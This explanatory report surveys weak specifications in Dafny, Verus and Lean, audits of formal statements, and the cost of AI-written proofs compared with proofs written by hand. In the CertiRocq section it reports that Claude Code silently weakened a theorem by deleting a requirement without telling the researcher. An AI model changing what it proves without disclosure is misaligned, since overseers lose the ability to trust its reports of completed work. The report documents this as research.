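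The tool produced a certificate of one kind or the other for 3,570 of 3,910 methods (91.3%). A Claude agent and the researchers completed the remaining 340, and a separate validator checked every certificate. In total, 3,323 specifications (85%) were weak. That share is a poor guide to ordinary Dafny code, because most of the methods came from VeriEquivBench, which deliberately includes incomplete specifications that are easier to verify.

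In Dafny-Synthesis, 19 of the 218 specifications were weak even though people had labelled them strong by hand. Among VeriEquivBench files with a single method, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong were weak. This 70% rate is probably inflated, because the study kept only methods that Dafny could verify, and methods are easier to verify against weak specifications.

A harness can also pass because no input satisfies the precondition. The validator checks for this by adding `assert false` to the end of the harness. If Dafny proves that assertion, the assumptions contradict each other and the validator rejects the certificate. But Dafny may fail to detect a contradiction, so Silva and colleagues still have to assume that the precondition can be satisfied.

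### One wrong output, or several right ones

A specification that requires a permutation of the input in descending order also allows exactly one output. DafnyCert would certify it as strong, even though the specification would be wrong for anyone who wanted ascending order. Silva and colleagues found a specification in Dafny-Synthesis that likewise determined a single result, but that result didn't match the task's description.

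The harness would also fail on many specifications that have nothing wrong with them. For example, Faria and colleagues specify a binary search that returns any position where the target occurs. Searching for 4 in [1, 4, 4, 6] may return 1 or 2, and their test accepts either. Many useful contracts allow more than one correct result in this way, such as one for a route planner that may return any of several equally short routes.

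The same contract, which accepts any match, would be too weak for the binary search in *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026), because that search must return the leftmost match. The formula is the same for both tasks and only the user's intent differs, so analyzing the formula cannot settle whether it is too weak. A certificate of weakness is still useful, because it gives the user two concrete outputs to compare, which is much easier than reading a formula and imagining what it fails to exclude.

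### Breaking the program on purpose

DafnyCert finds most of its alternative programs by mutation. It makes small changes to the code, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, and checks whether the result still verifies. Fonseca and colleagues did this by hand for IronFleet, a distributed system verified in Dafny. IronFleet's code carried out each request exactly once, but its specification didn't require this. They disabled the code that discards duplicate requests, and the program still verified.

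*MutDafny* (Amaral, 2025) automated the method with 40 kinds of change and applied it to 794 real Dafny programs. Manually analyzing some of the surviving mutants revealed five weak specifications, about one for every 241 lines of code examined.

The manual analysis is necessary because many mutants behave like the original program. For example, changing `<` to `<=` where a sorting program compares two numbers may only swap equal values, leaving the output unchanged. DafnyCert's results show that counting surviving mutants can mislead. Among the 324 methods with a mutation score but no certificate, 61 of the 72 strong specifications had at least one surviving mutant, and 21 weak ones had none. Running a surviving mutant and the original on the same inputs rules out equivalence whenever their outputs differ.

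Silva and colleagues added a change that replaces the whole body with default values, such as zero or, as in the sorting example, an empty list. It was the crudest change, but it exposed the most weak specifications, catching 69% of a sample of 431 on its own. Carefully written specifications would probably fail in subtler ways, though.

### Testing the specification itself

A specification can have tests of its own, and they need to include things it should reject. Agarwal and colleagues use four kinds. Their binary-search example, with the array [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] except where noted, shows what each can catch:

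| Test | Correct verdict | Faulty specification it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| the array as input | accept | requires every element to be larger than the last |
| the unsorted array [3, 2, 3] as input | reject | doesn't require a sorted array |
| −1 as the answer for 24, which is absent | accept | doesn't allow "not found" |
| position 3 as the answer for 20 | reject | doesn't require the leftmost match |

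Verus specifications are formulas and normally can't be run, so the researchers extended a Verus feature that compiles them into Rust. They took 581 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces, where contestants also submit inputs designed to make each other's programs fail. Those inputs supplied most of the cases that a specification should reject.

Language models wrote the specifications from the problem descriptions. These are the shares that passed:

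| Model | Only tests it should accept | All four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |

Nearly a fifth of the Codex specifications accepted every valid example but also at least one invalid one. Few of the model's failures came from an inability to solve the problem. In a subset of 187 problems for which Codex had written a faulty specification, it wrote a correct Python program for 153. Asking a model to review a specification is also no substitute for the tests, since Codex approved 49 of 191 faulty specifications it had written itself.

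Faria and colleagues had Dafny prove test assertions from the restored specifications, which is a neater version of this test. One test method sorts [7, 3, 4, 6] and asserts that the result is [3, 4, 6, 7]. Dafny can't prove this from a contract that also allows an empty list, so the test exposes the weak contract without anyone having to think of the empty list. The assertion also expresses what the user wants, so unlike the harness it can expose a specification that requires the wrong output.

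Tests still cover only the cases that somebody chose. A contract could pass the test above and still be wrong for lists with repeated values. Testing specifications also doesn't help with code that has no specification, such as the archive reader in lean-zip.

### Comparing it with a reference

In CLEVER, Thakur and colleagues require a proof that the generated specification is equivalent to a hidden one. This proof covers every input, but *VERINA* argues that developers who already had a correct specification would have little reason to generate another, so the method suits benchmarks better than everyday work.

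The reference specification can also be wrong, as it was for 80 of CLEVER's 161 problems. Sosso and colleagues counted 80 other problems in which both the reference and its helper definitions were sound. Over two runs, Claude wrote a defensible specification for 77 of these but could prove only 61 equivalent to the reference. English descriptions often leave edge cases open, such as what to return for an invalid input, and sensible people may resolve them differently. When asked for several readings of each unmatched problem, Claude produced 290 candidates, of which 15 matched. A proof of equivalence can also be vacuous, because any two specifications that nothing can satisfy are equivalent.

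As de Moura suggests, a simple program is sometimes a better reference than a formula. LARK, by Zhang and colleagues, uses ordinary PyTorch code as its reference and rejected every mutant that changed a program's meaning. This approach only works where someone can write a straightforward version of the program.

### What audits of Lean statements found

Mathematicians face the same problem when they translate a theorem into Lean, and auditors have examined far more of these statements than of program specifications. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in total. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, and the tool proved that 398 of these pointed to real faults, including 199 from unsound axioms in a single benchmark. The versions overlap, so these totals don't give an error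 rate.

One vacuous theorem concerned the smallest period of a repeating pattern. It assumed that no number below N was a period, but the Lean definition always counted 0 as a period. The assumption could never hold, so any conclusion followed. Missing conditions can also make a hard problem easy. The Lean statement of one of Paul Erdős's problems was weaker than he had intended, and nobody noticed until an AI system called Aristotle found a trivial proof of it.

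Faulty statements can also lower scores. Two small provers solved none of 20 unprovable statements, but after Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two.

The kernel doesn't detect any of this. *ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) audited 635 published proofs from two provers, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover. All of them passed the kernel check, though 11 also relied on compiled evaluation. Yet 15.2% of the formal statements in the test problems for DeepSeek's prover appeared not to match the problem in English. That figure comes from software that scores how similar two texts are in meaning, so it doesn't prove that any particular statement is wrong. It is within 1.2 percentage points of a rate that experts had found, but the two methods may not have flagged the same statements. The audit also found that the "released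 proofs" of a third system, Goedel-Prover-V2, were only the problem statements with `sorry` in place of each proof.

Careful human review reduces such errors but does not eliminate them. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 statements that people had translated and reviewed. Repeated audits with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol found translation mistakes in 11. In another seven, the original Annals paper had omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one. People confirmed the findings by hand, which matters because AI reviewers can raise many false alarms. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested the older GPT-5.2, it caught 91% of known faults, but only 24% of its warnings were correct.

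An agent can also look for vacuity by trying to prove too much. *The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) formalises a result in geometry that relies on theorems from earlier papers. Its authors had a GPT-6 Astra agent spend several hours trying to refute one of those theorems or prove a stronger result than they thought possible. Success would have exposed a contradiction or a bad definition, much as a verified `assert false` does in a Dafny harness. Failure is weaker evidence that no such flaw exists. An example that meets the definitions would show that they aren't empty, but nobody has yet constructed one in Lean for this result.

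### Are Lean specifications easier to review than Dafny's?

No published study appears to have given people the same specifications in Lean and Dafny and counted the faults they found. The existing audits can't substitute for such a study. Zeng and colleagues count 14 faulty entries among 50 expert-written Dafny programs and 80 among the 161 in the Lean benchmark CLEVER, but the tasks differ, and three AI agents searched CLEVER much more thoroughly.

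For sorting, the two are about equally long. In Lean the whole postcondition fits on one line:

```
(sort a).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (sort a).Perm a
```

A reader who knows the library can understand the Lean version at a glance. Anyone else has to look up `Pairwise` and `Perm`, whereas the Dafny version spells out the ordering with indices. Lean's richer logic therefore allows shorter statements, but more of their meaning is in definitions that the reviewer must also understand.

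Lean's arithmetic has traps that Dafny avoids. In Lean's natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0 and dividing by zero gives 0. In Dafny, 2 − 3 is −1, and the verifier rejects a specification that might divide by zero. Lean can also turn a mistyped name into a new hidden parameter, so a faulty statement still passes the type checker. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend switching that feature off.

A Lean user can state "this specification allows at most one output" as an ordinary theorem and have the kernel check the proof, whereas DafnyCert relies on Z3. This makes the test more trustworthy, but it doesn't show that the one permitted output is the right one. Dafny's specifications are probably safer for a newcomer to review when a program mostly does arithmetic on integers and arrays, but Lean's may be safer when correctness depends on concepts already in Lean's library.

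## Has AI made small-kernel verification affordable?

Somebody has to review the specification whichever checker a project uses. Proof assistants were much more expensive to use than Dafny or Verus because people had to write out proof steps that a solver would have found. Language models now write many of those steps at a fraction of the old cost, but they also make solver-backed proofs cheaper, so the choice between the two approaches depends on how much of the cost difference remains. No published study appears to have compared the costs of verifying the same system both ways, so the evidence has to come from separate projects.

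### The price before language models

The usual example is seL4, whose 2009 proof took 200,000 lines of Isabelle for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. Excluding the C code that the proof didn't cover raises the ratio to 27 to 1. *CSLib* (2026), a paper about a Lean library for computer science, gives a larger total for seL4, 480,000 lines of specification and proof, probably because people have kept extending the proofs as the kernel changed.

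Tan gives a much lower range for published verification projects, 3 to 10 lines of proof per line of code. But an operating-system kernel is harder to verify than most programs, so the difference doesn't measure how much extra work Isabelle requires.

The proofs also took a long time to write. Zhang and colleagues put the seL4 effort at about 20 person-years, or 10,000 lines per person-year. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), CompCert's 42,000 lines of Rocq took about 3 person-years, or 14,000 lines per person-year. At 200 working days a year, each person wrote 50 to 70 lines a day.

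### A compiler proof in five days

CertiRocq (formerly CertiCoq) compiles Rocq programs to C and WebAssembly, and its developers have proved much of it correct in Rocq. One of its steps gives a name to every intermediate result. In simplified form, it would turn the expression `n + sum (n - 1)` into:

```
let m = n - 1 in
let r = sum m in
let s = n + r in
s
```

A compiled program should give the same result as its source, but proving that for every possible program is difficult. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) describes how Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, wrote such a proof, which she had once started by hand and given up on.

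She first asked the model to finish her abandoned attempt of about 1,200 lines, but it kept repeating itself without making progress. She then told it to start again and follow the finished proof of a related compiler step, which had taken human experts several months to write. The model laid out the 13 cases of the main theorem, left marked gaps in the difficult ones, and filled the gaps one by one. The work took five days, and the model was active for about 63 hours of that time. It ran Rocq 872 times, and she sent it 114 prompts.

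The finished proof has 7,783 lines, compared with 5,294 for the proof it imitated. Paraskevopoulou wrote almost none of it, though she corrected two tactics near the end of one file. Her Claude subscription covered all the model's work, but she didn't record her own hours, so nobody can calculate the full cost. We also can't compare the five days directly with the several months, because the human experts had to invent the method that the model copied.

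The model also weakened a theorem without telling Paraskevopoulou. The older proof showed that the compiled program runs forever whenever the original does, by requiring it to take at least as many steps. That requirement fails here because applying one variable to another takes three steps in the source language and only two after compilation. The model deleted this requirement and proved the weaker statement. Paraskevopoulou noticed when a later theorem needed it. The completed result covers only programs that terminate, though she wrote in a later blog post that models had since helped her extend it to programs that run forever.

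### A borrow checker in 27 days

Move is a programming language for blockchain contracts. Like Rust, it has a borrow checker, which rejects programs that might use a reference to data that no longer exists. *Tracking Borrows with Regular Expressions* (Nowacki, Blackshear and colleagues, 2026) presents a new design for Move's borrow checker and a Lean proof that the design is sound.

If a program creates a reference to the field `f` of a record stored in variable `s`, then overwrites all of `s`, the reference may no longer point to anything valid. The new checker records which field names lead from one reference to another, using regular expressions to summarise paths through loops and function calls. It allows a write only if no other live reference points into the data being overwritten.

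One researcher, Ilya Sergey, produced the Lean development with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in 27 working days. It has about 39,000 lines, including about 23,000 of soundness proofs and 6,100 of tests, with no added axioms or unfinished proofs. Sergey chose the rules of the language and the overall structure of the proof. He rarely wrote proof scripts himself, but he had to keep breaking the work into separate lemmas.

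The model did best at repeating a known pattern. When the team added vectors to the language, the model updated more than 30 files in a day. It did worse when a proof needed a new idea. In one case, it tried to prove that all references in use at the same time are connected, which is false for references created independently, and Sergey had to find a different argument.

The 27 days is a measurement, but the figures for time saved are estimates, and they vary. Nowacki and colleagues write that a project of this kind would traditionally take a person-year, about seven times as long as 27 days, and conjecture that experts can now save a factor of ten or more. In a June 2026 talk, the Lean team estimated that it would take five to six months without AI, or about four times as long.

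The Lean proof also covers a model of the checker, not the production code. The team tested the model against the production checker on 156 programs. It also ran 31 programs to check that they behaved as expected, and used Lean to confirm that the theorem's 23 preconditions could hold for each one. Verifying the production checker would cost more.

### Three projects on production software

The Lean version of zlib, lean-zip, has the least human involvement of these cases but also the least information about cost. Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO ran the experiment with an ordinary version of Claude. De Moura describes the process in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*:

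1. The model wrote a readable Lean implementation of the compression format.
2. It ran zlib's existing tests on the new version until they passed.
3. It stated and proved the main properties, including that decompression reverses compression.
4. It began writing a faster version and proving it equivalent to the readable one.

De Moura gives no line count, working time or price. He explains that the theorem's one-gigabyte limit came from how the model built the proof, and he expects a human engineer would have removed it. In the version of the theorem shown in the June talk, the caller chooses the limit. The faults found in later testing were in code the theorem doesn't cover.

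Microsoft's SymCrypt project is closer to ordinary software development. Engineers write the cryptographic code in Rust, without keeping to a special subset for verification, and Aeneas translates it into Lean. They keep adding faster versions for particular processors, which also need proofs. Son Ho, who works on SymCrypt and helped create Aeneas, says in the talk, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." That would be a remarkable change from seL4, but the talk doesn't give the size of the verified code, the hours spent or the cost.

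Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, at least has a manual proof for comparison. Monad orders transactions before executing them, so it has to accept each one using an account balance that is a few blocks old. Category Labs proved in Rocq that every accepted transaction can still pay its fee when it runs. The proof took 4 person-weeks in July 2025. The company now thinks agents could do over 95% of the work and bring the time below one week, but it hasn't repeated the proof to test that estimate.

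That proof concerned a model of the rules. The developers later proved that the C++ function enforcing the rules matches the model, using BRiCk, a framework that represents C++ programs inside Rocq. BRiCk's conventional automation does most of the reasoning, and language models help with loop invariants and other parts that need some insight. In another C++ function, the proof exposed a pointer error that Claude Opus 4.8 had missed when asked to review the file for such errors.

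Category Labs reports that agents often need days to finish a proof, and sometimes spend those days trying to prove something false. The same agent may find a counterexample immediately if asked for one. The company therefore asks for counterexamples first and starts a proof only when the model can't find any. This saves money in both small-kernel and SMT-backed verification, since a false specification wastes an agent's time in Dafny too.

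### Solver-backed proofs got cheaper too

F* co-creator Nikhil Swamy ran the largest of these projects, described in *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (2026). He asked agents using Claude Opus 4.6 to verify algorithms from a standard textbook, *Introduction to Algorithms*. In about a month, they wrote over 100,000 lines of specifications, code and proofs for 52 algorithms and data structures. Swamy wrote none of it and gave instructions while doing other work.

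The agents quickly produced their first 10,000 lines, but many specifications guaranteed very little. The first specification for Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest routes from a starting point, required only that the distance from the starting point to itself be at most zero. A later version required each computed distance to be no greater than the true one, so a program that returned zero for everything would have passed. Swamy gave feedback on this algorithm about a dozen times before the specification required the exact distances.

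He estimates that a person still has to review about 5,000 lines of specification. His own review found an unnecessary check at the end of Dijkstra's algorithm that several rounds of AI review had missed. Human experts still need to review the full collection, so the month covers writing the proofs but not everything needed before someone could rely on them.

Other solver-backed projects report similar savings. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming* describes a memory manager for the OCaml language, written entirely by agents in more than 100,000 lines of F*. Milnes used AI to write and verify 121 variants of textbook algorithms in Verus, 81 of them parallel. The Rust implementation alone took 88 days, according to slides from the Topos Institute. In *Proofs Promptly*, Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues report that agents produced thousands of lines of checked code, but they call their account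 anecdotal.

The following table puts the projects with usable figures together, counting 200 working days in a person-year:

| Project | Checker | Lines | Time | Lines per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, by hand | Isabelle | 200,000 | 20 person-years | 50 |
| CompCert, by hand | Rocq | 42,000 | 3 person-years | 70 |
| CertiRocq step | Rocq | 7,783 | 5 days | 1,560 |
| Move borrow checker | Lean | 39,000 | 27 working days | 1,440 |
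| Textbook algorithms | F* | over 100,000 | about a month | over 3,300 |

The AI-assisted projects produced text at least 20 times faster than the older ones. That doesn't mean verification takes 20 times less work, because models write longer proofs and some of these totals include code and tests. The last three rows also use calendar days rather than days of human work.

The F* project produced about twice as many lines per day as the Lean and Rocq projects, but it verified familiar algorithms, and many of its specifications were weak at first. The table therefore can't show which route takes less work, though it does show that both now take far less than verification by hand.

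### The case for the small kernel

De Moura argues that proofs were always desirable but cost too much to write by hand. If models write them, a team can choose its checker for reasons other than that cost. He would choose one with a small kernel, several independent implementations and feedback after every proof step.

Leonardo de Moura has an interest in this conclusion because he created Lean, but he also created Z3. According to the Lean talk, Z3 helped Microsoft find thousands of defects, but proofs about whole programs kept breaking after minor edits. He started Lean in 2013 to combine automated and interactive proving.

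His argument is strongest on labour. If a kernel proof needs four times as many lines, the extra length is a serious obstacle for an expert who writes 50 lines a day, but a much smaller one for an agent that writes over a thousand. The extra lines also add little to the reviewer's work, since the kernel checks them.

The stability of small-kernel proofs is a weaker advantage than it used to be. A finished kernel proof doesn't depend on how a solver searches, so a new version of Z3 can't break it. But the Move project found that agents are good at repairing proofs, and they repair Dafny proofs well too. A broken solver proof therefore takes less effort to fix than it did when a person had to investigate each one.

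Checking speed has also improved. Velvet, the Dafny-style verifier in Lean, was slower than Dafny in its published tests. According to the June talk, a preliminary version built on Lean's new SymM framework is faster than Dafny on 24 of 27 benchmark programs. The tests come from Lean's developers and the programs are small, but the result suggests that much of the earlier delay came from Lean's older tactic framework rather than from checking proofs in a kernel.

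### Costs that remain

Large programs still cause trouble. Andres Erbsen, a verification engineer at Google, devised a simple test that reads a number b, copies it to a, and then repeats these two lines n times:

```
a := a + a
a := a - b
```

Each repetition doubles a and subtracts b, which leaves a equal to b. A person can see that the result never changes. With Lean's default tactics, however, a program twice as long takes more than twice as long to verify. With SymM, proof time grows in proportion to program length up to 1,000 repetitions. The Lean team says that without SymM, verifying something as large as the Signal messaging software would be too slow.

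A proof about a real program also needs an accurate mathematical description of the programming language. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* says that researchers have built dozens of incompatible descriptions of C, so a proof based on one is often useless to a project based on another. Verus users avoid much of this work because its developers have already built a translation for the parts of Rust it supports.

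Existing translators support only some code. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* explains how the company uses Aeneas and a similar tool, Hax, to verify cryptographic software in Lean. At the time, Aeneas couldn't translate some generic functions or calls to outside libraries, so the company sometimes had to rewrite the mathematical core of a function in simpler Rust and verify that instead. It considers the two versions equivalent, but a proof about the simpler version doesn't establish that. The work went much more smoothly for SymCrypt, so the effort required depends heavily on the code.

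Kernel-checked proofs need upkeep as well. Runtime Verification's tools and libraries required different versions of Lean, so it couldn't combine them in one project until the maintainers agreed on a common version. Changes to the program can require just as much work. Category Labs proved that an earlier version of Monad's parallel block execution gives the same result as running transactions one at a time. That proof used simplified code and doesn't cover changes made since February 2025, so the company is now adapting it.

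Expert knowledge remains scarce. Paraskevopoulou attributes her success partly to having a finished proof for the model to follow and knowing enough to recognise the model's mistakes. A company with neither might get stuck where her first attempt did. Dafny and F* users need experts too, but those experts have less proof structure to supervise when a solver handles most of the routine reasoning.

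Published cases probably also overstate the savings. People are more likely to write about a proof that succeeded than one they abandoned. Those reporting these cases include the creators of Lean and F*, researchers extending their own earlier work, and companies that sell verification or use it to promote their products.

### A worked comparison

The remaining price difference depends on the project, but an invented example shows which costs matter. Suppose a company wants to verify a 1,000-line module under these assumptions:

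- An expert costs $1,000 a day.
- The solver-backed version needs 5,000 lines of proof, and the kernel-checked version needs 20,000.
- An expert writes 50 lines of proof a day by hand, as in the seL4 project.
- An expert can supervise 1,000 lines a day of a model's work, which is slower than in the CertiRocq and Move projects.
- The model costs $0.50 per finished line, including failed attempts.
- Writing and reviewing the specification takes 20 days on either route.

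| Cost | Solver-backed | Small kernel | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | $20,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| Proof written by hand | $100,000 | $400,000 | $300,000 |
| **Total by hand** | **$120,000** | **$420,000** | **$300,000** |
| Supervision of the model | $5,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| Model use | $2,500 | $10,000 | $7,500 |
| **Total with a model** | **$27,500** | **$50,000** | **$22,500** |

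The kernel-checked version still costs almost twice as much as the solver-backed version, but the extra cost falls by more than 90%. The specification, which was a small part of the total when people wrote the proofs, is now the largest cost of the solver-backed version.

The example leaves out the cost of describing the program in the proof assistant. If no translator supports the code and an expert needs 40 days to write that description, the kernel-checked version costs $90,000, more than three times as much as the solver-backed one. This largely cancels the savings from cheap proofs, and most of the extra cost comes from describing the program rather than verifying it.

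Runtime Verification's pilot projects suggest that $50,000 may be too low. These projects usually take two engineers four to eight weeks and cover a single function or small module. At $1,000 per engineer per day, that is $40,000 to $80,000, probably for fewer than 1,000 lines. Part of the time goes into preparing the code and setting up the tools, so later modules should cost less.

Whether the kernel is worth the extra money depends on what a false "verified" verdict could cost. If such a mistake would cost $10 million, paying $22,500 more is worthwhile when the kernel reduces the chance of that loss by at least 0.225 percentage points. If the company also has to spend 40 days on a translator, the minimum reduction rises to 0.625 points. At the old difference of $300,000, the kernel would have had to reduce the chance by 3 points.

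A bank or blockchain company might reasonably pay that much for a module that controls large sums, while the developer of an ordinary website probably wouldn't. But nobody has measured how often Dafny, Verus or F* certifies a faulty program in normal use, so a company would have to guess that rate, which is the most important number in this calculation. It could also spend the same $22,500 on another 22 days of specification review, which might prevent more failures than a better checker.
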